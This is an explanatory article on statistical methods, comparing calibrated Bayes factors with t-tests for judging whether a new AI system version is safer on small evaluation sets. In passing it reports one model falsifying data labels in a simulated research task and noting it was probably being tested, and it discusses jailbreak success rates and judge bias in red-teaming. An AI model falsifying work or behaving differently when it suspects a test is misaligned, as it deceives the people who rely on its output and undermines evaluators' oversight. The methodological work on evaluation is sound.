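# Bayes factors with calibrated Type I error versus the t-test for comparing two AI systems on small evaluation sets

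## The problem: two systems, few trials and two kinds of test

When a developer releases a new version of an AI system, an evaluator usually runs the old and new versions on a set of tasks and compares their scores on a measure of safety, such as how often each complies with dangerous requests. The scores almost always differ. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of ten percentage points over several thousand tasks, but it is a plausible one over ten or twenty, and someone still has to decide from those few tasks whether the new version is safer.

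The standard tool for that decision is the t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the random variation in the scores. An alternative is the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if the systems differ than if they do not. An evaluator can set the Bayes factor's cut-off for announcing a difference so that false alarms occur at a conventional rate, usually 5%. The open question is whether this calibrated Bayes factor finds more real differences than the t-test on small evaluation sets, and if so, why.

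The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a comparison of this kind in spring 2026. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Success measures a dangerous ability, so a lower score is safer. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that a checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 and "delivered stronger cyber results than the previous version".

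AISI reported no statistical test of that contrast. Its chart of the average number of completed steps has a shaded band from the worst attempt to the best, which shows how much single attempts vary, not how much the average would change if AISI ran ten more. Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded. If we split the twenty attempts at random into two groups of ten, the groups differ by three or more successes in 37% of splits. The increase from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own, and AISI's claim depends on its other result, that the newer checkpoint also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never solved it.

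Some differences between systems are so large that a small sample shows them without a statistical test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a trial by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which models labelled data for a simulated research project. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had reservations because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, a problem that no significance test corrects. The choice of statistical method matters when the gap is large enough to interest a decision-maker but small enough to have arisen by chance.

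### Why the sets stay small

Good test questions are expensive. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts that took an estimated 2 million dollars' worth of work by law students and experienced attorneys. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Other sets on their list are smaller still: 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE Bench, an average of 55 examples per task in LiveBench, 20 questions in a LangChain benchmark of tool use, and 15 problems in the mathematics competition AIME. SWE Bench Verified is large by comparison, with 500 programming problems. Even with a large benchmark, an evaluator who wants to know about one kind of task can use only the part that covers it.

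Safety evaluations have additional costs. To learn how well human experts do on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had to recruit 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). Long agent runs, in which a model works through many steps by itself, also use up computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its network attack. AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but AISI says that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared Astra with its predecessor on ten long scenarios and found average success rates of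 59% for Astra and 27% for its predecessor.

Human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, are scarcer than computing time, and their work has become slower. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. Better safeguards thus leave the evaluator with fewer successful attacks to count. Evaluators' access to a system can also be short, as when Apollo had three days with Astra.

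A Bayesian calculation does not supply the information missing from a small evaluation set. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used one to place new models in a ranking of six known ones, first with 50 questions and then with fewer. With 20 questions, the most probable rank still had a probability of at least 65%, but with ten or fewer it had less than 50%. Ranking differs from comparing two versions, but ten answers provide limited information for either task.

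### Errors of two kinds

A classical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no difference between the two systems. In its weaker form, the hypothesis is that the systems have equal mean scores. In its stronger form, it is that their scores follow the same distribution, with the same spread as well as the same mean. Two systems with equal means satisfy only the weaker form if one system's scores vary more than the other's.

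A Type I error, or false alarm, is reporting a difference when the null hypothesis is true. Its probability is the Type I error rate, also called the size of the test. The evaluator chooses a target for this rate in advance, written α and usually set at 0.05. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. It always refers to a difference of a stated magnitude, since large differences are easier to detect than small ones. An evaluator could get perfect power by always reporting a difference, or avoid all false alarms by never reporting one, so statisticians fix α first and then compare tests by their power.

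The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The 37% from the card-dealing exercise above is a p-value. An evaluator who sets α at 0.05 and announces a difference only when the p-value is at most α will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the comparisons where no difference exists, provided the calculation matches how the data arose. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the systems are equal.

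Low power can make published safety results hard to interpret. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor in eight categories of disallowed content, using an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where exactly one of the two versions fails. OpenAI marked two categories as significantly changed and described the others as "comparable", which it defined as not significantly different. On a scale where 1 is best, it marked the drop in the score for sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806, but not the larger drop for hateful content, from 0.904 to 0.827. This is probably because the categories differ in their number of prompts, or in the number on which the versions disagreed, but the table lists neither. "Comparable" may therefore cover both categories where the two versions behave alike and categories where OpenAI had too few prompts to tell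 whether they do.

### The t-test

The t-test divides an observed difference by an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one sample to the next. Suppose system A has $n_A$ scores with mean $\bar y_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and system B likewise, on separate sets of tasks. The two-sample t-test uses

$$t=\frac{\bar y_A-\bar y_B}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}},\qquad s_p^2=\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2+(n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}.$$

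If both systems face the same $n$ tasks, the evaluator can take the difference $D_i$ on each task and forget the original scores. The paired t-test is then

$$t=\frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean of the differences and $s_D$ their standard deviation. In both cases the evaluator announces a difference if $t$ lies far enough from zero in either direction.

How far $t$ must be from zero to be significant depends on the sample size. With many tasks, the cut-off for α = 0.05 is 1.96, from the normal distribution. With few tasks, the standard deviation in the denominator is an imprecise estimate and is sometimes much too small by chance, which inflates $t$. Student's t distribution accounts for this exactly, raising the cut-off for a paired test to 2.26 with ten tasks and 2.78 with five.

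For example, a new version's safety scores, out of 100, might differ from the old version's by 12, 3, −4, 9, 15, 0, 7 and 6 points on eight tasks. The mean gain is 6 and the standard deviation is 6.2, so $t$ = 6/(6.2/√8) ≈ 2.7. The cut-off for eight tasks is 2.36, and the p-value is about 0.03. An evaluator who used the normal distribution instead would get a p-value below 0.007 and be much more confident than the data warrant. Pairing the scores by task also matters. If tasks vary in difficulty, so that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 15, a two-sample test of the same 6-point gain gives $t$ = 0.8, which is far from significant.

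The 5% rate is exact only if the scores, or the differences in the paired case, are independent and normally distributed. Independence means that the result on one task carries no information about the luck on the next. The two-sample formula above also assumes that both systems have the same true variance. Welch's test, a common variant, instead estimates the two variances separately and adjusts the cut-off. Normality matters little in large samples, because the average of many independent scores is close to normal whatever the distribution of the scores (the central limit theorem). With eight tasks, an evaluator cannot rely on this theorem, and eight scores are too few to check whether the distribution is normal.

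Pass/fail scores violate the t-test's normality assumption. If both versions pass every task, all the differences are zero, so the standard error is zero and $t$ is undefined. Bowyer and colleagues measured a less extreme failure in intervals around a single model's pass rate, calculated with a multiplier of 1.96. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so a test that rejects any value outside such an interval has a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. The t-test's larger cut-offs account for uncertainty in the standard deviation, but they don't correct for the non-normality of pass/fail scores.

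### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor, written BF10, compares the null hypothesis with an alternative, whereas a p-value concerns only the null. It is the probability of the observed data under the hypothesis of a difference, divided by their probability under the null. Neither hypothesis is specific enough to determine this probability by itself. Under the null, for example, the two pass rates are equal, but their value is unknown. The evaluator therefore states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and calculates each probability in the ratio by averaging the likelihood (the probability of the data for given values of those quantities) over the prior.

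AISI's two results can illustrate the Bayes factor. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that each checkpoint has its own success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally probable beforehand. Averaged over these rates, each count of successes from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1 in 11, so the pair "3 and 6" has a probability of 1 in 121. Under the null hypothesis, the checkpoints share one unknown rate, again with all values equally probable, and the pair has a probability of about 1 in 140. The Bayes factor is 140/121, or roughly 1.2. The data are only slightly more probable if the checkpoints differ, so an evaluator who began undecided should remain undecided.

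Averaging over possible rates keeps the Bayes factor from automatically favoring the more flexible hypothesis. Two separate rates can fit any pair of results at least as well as one shared rate, but the hypothesis that allows them must spread its probability over many pairs that did not occur. The averaging also makes the Bayes factor depend on the prior. An evaluator who had expected only small differences would average over different rates and get a different Bayes factor from the same twenty attempts.

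A widely used scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys labels a Bayes factor above 3 "substantial" evidence, above 10 "strong" and above 30 "very strong". These labels grade the evidence in one data set. They do not indicate how often a Bayes factor will pass 10 when two systems are identical, because the calculation does not consider repetitions of the experiment. That frequency depends on the number of scores and on the priors. In *A frequentist two-sample test based on Bayesian model selection*, Berkes and Fiser (2011) simulated normal data with no difference between the groups. With their priors, a cut-off of 10 produced false alarms in 9% of data sets when each group had three scores, in 5% when it had ten and in 4% when it had a hundred. A cut-off of 3 produced false alarms in 22% of data sets with three scores per group, and the rate never fell below 15%.

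The false alarm rate matters to an organisation that compares versions all year, though a committed Bayesian may dismiss it because the evaluator has only one data set to interpret and no use for hypothetical repetitions. Such an organisation does repeat the test. If it makes twenty comparisons between versions that do not differ, it will get an average of one false alarm at a rate of 5% and more than four at a rate of 22%. Each false alarm may delay a release or give false reassurance.

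Calibration lets an evaluator control the Bayes factor's false-alarm rate. The evaluator generates many data sets in which the null hypothesis is true, computes the Bayes factor for each, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of them exceed. The Bayes factor then serves as a test statistic, like $t$ in a t-test, and grows as the data look less like the null. A badly chosen prior can still reduce power, but it no longer raises the false-alarm rate, so long as the generated data resemble what the real systems would produce if they did not differ. Berkes and Fiser proposed this method in 2011 for the small samples, of roughly 3 to 50 observations, that are common in the life sciences. Their "m-test" computes Bayes factors for several kinds of difference and uses the largest as its statistic.

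When both tests have the same 5% Type I error rate, an evaluator can compare them on power alone. If the calibrated Bayes factor has more power, the advantage could have several explanations. Averaging over unknown quantities might extract more information from a few scores than the t-test does. The t-test's actual Type I error rate might also be below 5% on awkward data, in which case recalibrating it would recover the same power without a Bayes factor. Or the tests might be sensitive to different kinds of difference. A Bayes factor that counts unequal spread as a difference can detect one when a new version is less consistent but no safer on average, while the t-test compares only the means.

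## What to decide before running the comparison

### Comparable scores

Both tests take the scores as given. If an evaluator attacks one system harder than the other, or scores the two by different rules, a significant result may reflect the procedure rather than a difference between the systems. This risk is greatest for the attack success rate, nominally the share of red-team attempts that elicit the prohibited behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers use this name for several different quantities.

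One of their examples compares two methods of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But for each harmful request, they drew one response with the older method and 392 with their own, which they counted as a success if the response that a scoring model rated most harmful was in fact harmful. A request with a 1% chance of success on one attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two rates cannot show which method is better.

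Unequal numbers of attempts would also distort a comparison of two versions. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 tries at each request, the success rate was 0.83. An earlier study that allowed one try had reported 0.31, though with a different judge. Even equal numbers of attempts may not make the comparison fair. If red-teamers tune their prompts against the old version and only replay them on the new one, the new version will probably look safer than it is.

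The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can also create a false difference between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates average 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second system. A larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident of the false difference. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In one study of a jailbreak, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. An evaluator should therefore use the same judge for both systems and check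 a sample of its decisions on each system by hand.

The judge needs a written criterion of success, and the prompts have to fit it. One benchmark listed ten prompts as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly violated it. On prompts like the other nine, a system that answers more questions would appear less safe. The two systems also need the same tools and computing budget. According to Executive Gov, draft guidance from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, lists comparability across models as a design principle and treats internet access as an especially important choice, because models may search for the answers.

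The evaluator should also say which tasks the conclusion covers. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider population of tasks they represent. A claim about the wider population is uncertain because another draw of tasks would have given different scores. The calculations below are for claims about the wider population and treat the benchmark's tasks as a random sample from it.

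### The same tasks or separate ones

Giving both versions the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the two versions' scores on a randomly drawn task, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and correlation $\rho$. The variance of the difference $D=Y_A-Y_B$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=E\big[\big((Y_A-\mu_A)-(Y_B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big]=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

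and the variance of the mean difference over $n$ independent tasks is this figure divided by $n$. If each version gets its own $n$ tasks, the scores are uncorrelated and the last term disappears. With equal standard deviations, pairing therefore multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$, and the number of tasks needed for a given precision falls by the same factor. The correlation is positive when the versions tend to find the same tasks hard, which is likely if one is an update of the other.

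*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the saving on real data in 40 pairwise comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. The unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. For the middle half of the comparisons, the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75. This factor counts the items each model must answer, so an evaluator who has to write a separate set of tasks for each version would need to write twice as many in total.

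The greater precision from pairing does not always change the verdict. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference by about a fifth, but 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without it. Pairing also leaves the t-test fewer independent values from which to estimate the variance, which raises the cut-off slightly. With ten tasks, the cut-off is 2.26 for the paired test and 2.10 for a two-sample test with ten scores per version. A correlation of 0.2 between the two versions' scores more than makes up for this.

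Some designs don't produce natural pairs. In AISI's comparison of two checkpoints, for example, one checkpoint's fourth attempt didn't correspond to any particular attempt by the other. Human red-teamers can try the same requests on both versions, but they learn as they go, so they should test the versions in random order.

### Two meanings of "no difference"

Suppose the old version's safety score on a new task is equally likely to be 66, 68, 70, 72 or 74, and the new version's is equally likely to be 40, 55, 70, 85 or 100. Both means are 70, so the hypothesis of equal means is true even though the hypothesis of identical distributions is false. An evaluator interested in average safety should want the test to find no difference, but one who regards any score below 50 as dangerous should want it to detect the change, because the new version scores below 50 on a fifth of tasks.

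Attack success rates can hide the same distinction. Suppose one system always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 20% with one attempt per request. With ten attempts, the first system still complies with only 20 requests, but the second complies at least once with about 89. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, left the one-attempt rate near 0.2 over most of the range but spread the successes over more requests, so the rate with 49 attempts rose.

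The choice of null hypothesis also determines whether the test's error rate is correct. A permutation test shuffles the system labels many times and rejects the null if the observed difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. If the null is that the two systems' score distributions are identical, the false-alarm rate is exact. If the null is only that their means are equal, Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that the rate can be wrong even in large samples when the groups differ in both spread and size. For example, suppose the new version's scores have three times the standard deviation of the old version's, and the evaluator collects one new score for every four old ones. Their formulas imply that a nominal 5% test of the difference in means then raises a false alarm about 25% of the time. If the evaluator instead collects four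 new scores for every old one, the rate falls to about 0.1%, and the test will miss many real differences.

Chung and Romano also warn of errors of direction, in which the test leads to the conclusion that the new version is better when its mean is lower. Collecting the same number of scores from each version removes the problem in large samples. So does dividing the difference in means by a standard error that allows for unequal variances, as Welch's test does, before shuffling the labels.

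### One direction or two

A two-sided test can detect a change in either direction, while a one-sided test puts all of α in one direction, which lowers the large-sample cut-off from 1.96 to 1.64 at α = 0.05. Lakens (2016) estimates that this reduces the required sample by about 20% and recommends one-sided tests whenever the researcher has predicted a direction, preferably in a registered plan. Andrew Gelman, in *One-tailed or two-tailed?* (2014), describes the two-sided p-value as more standard but notes that practice varies.

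A two-sided test is the safer default for evaluating a new version of an AI system. A one-sided test for improvement cannot detect a decline in safety, however large, and developers sometimes make a system worse while trying to fix it. The one-sided test is reasonable if "no change" and "worse" would lead to the same decision, such as keeping the old version. The evaluator must choose the direction before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards to match the data doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%.

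Lakens (2016) suggests a compromise between one-sided and two-sided tests that splits α unequally, for example 0.04 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. A safety evaluator could use the larger share to detect deterioration. The Bayes factor involves the same choice of direction, since its alternative hypothesis can allow for changes in both directions or only one. If a one-sided Bayes factor performs better than a two-sided t-test, the whole advantage may come from testing only one direction.

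### The smallest difference that matters

The required number of tasks depends on the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, advises researchers to consider the smallest effect of practical interest. The true difference is unknown, and an estimate from a small pilot may be much too high.

Suppose the true mean difference is $\delta$ and the per-task differences have standard deviation $\sigma_D$. The mean of $N$ differences has a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt N$, and a two-sided test at α = 0.05 rejects the null when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to pass that point, $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So $\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D/\sqrt N$, or in general

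$$N=\left(\frac{(z_\alpha+z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

To detect a difference of 10 points when the paired differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, the evaluator needs (2.80 × 50/10)² = 14² = 196 pairs, or about 155 with a one-sided test. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which tested an added safety layer, fixed the smallest clinically meaningful effect in advance, equivalent to about 10 points for rates near 50%, and calculated a sample size of 197 conversations per model.

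A standard deviation of 50 points is realistic for pass/fail results. On each task, the difference between the two systems' scores is 100, 0 or −100 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the variance of these differences is roughly the share of discordant pairs, the tasks on which exactly one system fails. If a quarter of the tasks are discordant, the variance is about 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, or 50 points. Comparing systems that seldom disagree takes fewer tasks.

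The formula requires the standard deviation of the differences, which the evaluator can estimate from earlier versions or a pilot. Kotawala shows that three common power calculators make it easy to use one system's standard deviation by mistake when adjusting an unpaired result for correlation. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this mistake gives 515 items, half of the correct 1,028.

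Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest one that a fixed number of pairs can detect with 80% power. The table shows this difference for a standard deviation of 50 points, next to a more exact figure for the t-test.

| Pairs | Detectable difference, formula | Detectable difference, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 points | 58 points |
| 20 | 31 points | 33 points |
| 40 | 22 points | 23 points |
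| 100 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 196 | 10 points | 10 points |

The formula is too optimistic for small samples because it treats the standard deviation as known. The last column uses the noncentral t distribution, as described in *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistics package. It assumes that the differences are normally distributed. A calibrated Bayes factor would have to improve on these figures when testing the same null hypothesis in the same directions to justify the extra work.

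If the paired differences have a population standard deviation of 50 points, an evaluator with eight pairs has less than a 10% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. If the sample's standard deviation is also 50, the observed difference must be at least 42 points to be significant, so a significant result would overstate the true difference at least fourfold.

With pass/fail results, an exact test on discordant pairs also needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance at 0.05 (Sethi 2026, *Consistency Is Not Correction*). In one of the paper's experiments, a model had answered only 4 of 60 questions wrongly, so even correcting all four would have given a p-value of 0.125. Similarly, a safety evaluator whose old version fails on four red-team prompts cannot show that any new version is significantly safer on that set. The evaluator can find this out before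 the comparison by counting the old version's failures.

When the budget fixes the number of tasks, Lakens recommends reporting which differences the design could detect. He also says that the usual target of 80% power lacks a solid justification. If someone must choose between the versions anyway, even a few scores reduce the risk of a wrong choice. A higher α may be sensible when a missed deterioration would do more harm than a false alarm. With 20 pairs, raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the formula's detectable difference from 31 to 24 points. Averaging several runs of each task can lower it further, while related tasks raise it. An evaluator who may stop early needs a stopping rule in the plan.

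Researchers can also use the detectable difference to interpret their results afterwards. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study with 36 programming tasks, one wording change appeared to improve a model's results by 27.6 points. For that model, the design could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points, so the researchers concluded that they could neither show nor rule out an improvement of 27.6 points.

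## Computing the Bayes factor

For continuous scores, an evaluator can compute the Bayes factor from the same few numbers as the t-test. Suppose two versions of a system attempt the same eight tasks, and the new version's safety scores differ from the old version's by 4, 7, −2, 9, 3, 6, −1 and 6 points. The mean gain is 4 points and the standard deviation is 3.85, so $t$ = 4/(3.85/√8) = 2.94. The two-sided p-value is about 0.022, so the difference is significant in a t-test at α = 0.05.

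### The closed form

The null hypothesis is that the true mean difference $\delta$ is zero. The alternative needs a prior for how large the difference might be. Gonen, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *The Bayesian two-sample t-test*, place this prior on the standardised difference $d=\delta/\sigma_D$, where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. The same prior then works for a score out of 100 and a score out of 5. In the simplest version, the prior for $d$ is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean zero, which makes improvement and deterioration equally probable. With $\sigma=1$, the prior probability that the true difference is smaller than $\sigma_D$ in either direction is 68%, if there is a difference.

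The standard deviation $\sigma_D$ is a nuisance parameter, meaning it is unknown but is not what the evaluator wants to test. Gonen and colleagues give it the same vague prior under both hypotheses. This prior does not integrate to 1, so it contains an arbitrary constant, which cancels in the Bayes factor. With this prior, the Bayes factor depends on the data only through $t$.

To derive it, divide the top and bottom of $t$ by $\sigma_D$:

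$$t=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar D/\sigma_D}{s_D/\sigma_D}.$$

For a given $d$, the numerator has a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt n\,d$ and variance 1. Averaging over the prior for $d$ gives a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1+n\sigma^2$. The denominator does not depend on $d$. So under the alternative, $t$ follows Student's t distribution stretched by a factor of $\sqrt{1+n\sigma^2}$, while under the null it follows the unstretched distribution. With $\nu$ degrees of freedom, Student's density is proportional to $(1+t^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$. Dividing the stretched density by the unstretched one gives

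$$BF_{10}=(1+n\sigma^2)^{-1/2}\left[\frac{1+t^2/\nu}{1+t^2/\big(\nu(1+n\sigma^2)\big)}\right]^{(\nu+1)/2}.$$

In a paired comparison, $n$ is the number of tasks and $\nu=n-1$. If versions A and B are tested on separate sets of $n_A$ and $n_B$ tasks, $n=1/(1/n_A+1/n_B)$ and $\nu=n_A+n_B-2$, so eight tasks for each version give $n=4$ and $\nu=14$. Gonen and colleagues publish the inverse ratio, in which small values are evidence against the null.

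In the example, $t^2/\nu$ = 1.231 and, with $\sigma=1$, $1+n\sigma^2$ = 9. The Bayes factor is

$$BF_{10}=\frac{1}{\sqrt 9}\left(\frac{2.231}{1.137}\right)^4\approx 4.94.$$

The observed $t$ is about five times as probable if the versions differ as if they do not. An evaluator who began with even odds should now put the probability of a difference at 4.94/5.94, or 83%. That leaves 17% for the null hypothesis, much more than the p-value of 0.022.

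For a fixed number of tasks and a fixed $\sigma$, this Bayes factor depends on the data only through $|t|$ and rises as $|t|$ rises. A cut-off on the Bayes factor is therefore equivalent to a cut-off on $|t|$. An evaluator who calibrates it to a 5% false-alarm rate will declare a difference on exactly the same data sets as with a two-sided t-test at the same level. To gain power, the evaluator needs either a prior that favours one direction, or a different model of the scores.

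### The width of the prior

The evaluator has to choose $\sigma$, and the choice matters. The table gives the Bayes factor for the same eight differences under nine priors.

| Standard deviation of the prior, σ | BF10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 1/3 | 2.42 |
| 0.5 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

The Bayes factor is close to 1 when the prior is very narrow, because the alternative is then almost the same as the null. A very wide prior puts most of the alternative's probability on enormous differences, which fit the data badly. At $\sigma=100$ the Bayes factor is 11 to 1 in favour of the null, although the observed gain is more than one standard deviation. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) calls this drift towards the null "Bartlett's paradox". An evaluator therefore cannot express ignorance by making the prior as wide as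 possible.

Among zero-centred normal priors, the one with $1+n\sigma^2=t^2$ gives the largest Bayes factor for the alternative. For these scores, the maximum is 4.95, at $\sigma$ = 0.98, so $\sigma=1$ happens to give nearly the strongest evidence possible with such a prior. An evaluator who tried several widths and reported the largest Bayes factor would overstate the evidence, which is a reason to fix $\sigma$ in the plan.

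Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the prior's standard deviation to see how much the result changes. Here this gives Bayes factors of 3.61 and 3.72, so the conclusion is fairly stable around $\sigma=1$. It is less stable if the evaluator expects small differences. In a reanalysis of a blood-pressure trial, Gonen and colleagues chose $\sigma=1/3$ because they thought a standardised difference above 1 was unlikely. That prior would reduce the Bayes factor for the eight tasks to 2.42, partly because the tasks' observed standardised difference is 1.04.

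Psychologists often call standardised differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, but these benchmarks may not suit paired AI evaluations. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9, for example, a given gain in points is more than twice as large in units of $\sigma_D$ as in units of one version's standard deviation. Differences between earlier versions on similar tasks are a better guide.

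With a fixed cut-off, the prior's width also changes how often the test finds a real difference. Wang and Liu (2015), in *A simple two-sample Bayesian t-test for hypothesis testing*, simulated groups of 100 scores with a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The Bayes factor exceeded 1 in 85% of data sets with $\sigma=0.1$, but in only 28% with $\sigma=5$. This gap would vanish if they calibrated a separate cut-off for each prior, because both Bayes factors rank the data sets identically.

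As $t$ grows, the closed-form Bayes factor approaches a ceiling of $(1+n\sigma^2)^{\nu/2}$. With $\sigma=1$, the ceiling is 2,187 for eight tasks, which is no obstacle in practice, but only 4 for three tasks. An evaluator who required a Bayes factor of 10 could therefore never report a difference from three tasks, even if the new version scored almost exactly 30 points higher on each.

### Priors that expect an improvement

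Gonen and colleagues also allow the prior to have a nonzero mean. For clinical trials, they suggest centring it on the difference that the trial was designed to detect. At 80% power this difference is $2.80/\sqrt n$, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula. A standard deviation of $2.19/\sqrt n$ then gives a 10% prior probability that the difference is in the wrong direction. With eight tasks, the prior has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.77, and the Bayes factor in the example rises from 4.94 to about 9.8.

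Almost all of this increase comes from predicting the direction. An evaluator who kept $\sigma=1$ but ruled out deterioration would also get about 9.8. But predicting an improvement weakens the evidence when the new version turns out worse, so the reasons for preferring a two-sided t-test in safety work apply equally here.

### The Cauchy prior

The most common default replaces the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. Harold Jeffreys used it for the one-sample problem in the 1940s, and Arnold Zellner and Aloysius Siow extended his approach to regression in 1980. In 2009 Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues recommended it to psychologists for t-tests. Software manuals call the result the "JZS" Bayes factor, after Jeffreys, Zellner and Siow.

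A Cauchy prior with scale $\gamma$ puts half its probability between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, it gives a probability of 20% to standardised differences larger than 3 in either direction, while a normal prior with $\sigma=1$ gives them 0.3%. The Bayes factor no longer has a closed form, but it needs only one numerical integral. As Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers (2017), in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests*, write it,

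$$BF_{10}=\frac{\displaystyle\int T_\nu\big(t\mid\sqrt n\,d\big)\,\frac{\gamma}{\pi(\gamma^2+d^2)}\,\mathrm{d}d}{T_\nu(t\mid 0)},$$

where $T_\nu(t\mid a)$ is the density of the noncentral t distribution, the distribution of $t$ when the true difference is $a$ standard errors. Replacing the Cauchy density with any other proper prior gives the corresponding Bayes factor.

The Cauchy prior is equivalent to a normal prior with an uncertain $\sigma$, so its Bayes factor is an average of closed-form values like those in the table above. For the eight tasks it is about 3.5 with $\gamma=1$ and 3.6 with $\gamma=1/\sqrt2$, the current standard in psychology. Both are lower than 4.94 because the average includes values of $\sigma$ that fit the data less well. The advantage of the Cauchy prior is that its Bayes factor grows without limit as $t$ does. Wang and Liu put a different distribution on $\sigma$,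 chosen to keep the formula in closed form, and the version they use for comparison gives 2.5 here. Defensible defaults can therefore differ by a factor of two on the same eight scores.

### The BIC approximation

Kass and Raftery describe a shortcut that avoids stating a prior at all. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores each hypothesis by its best fit to the data and subtracts a penalty for each free parameter, which grows with the logarithm of the sample size. The difference between two scores approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, rewrote the approximation so that a reader can apply it to a published t-test. For a paired comparison it becomes

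$$BF_{10}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu}\right)^{n/2}.$$

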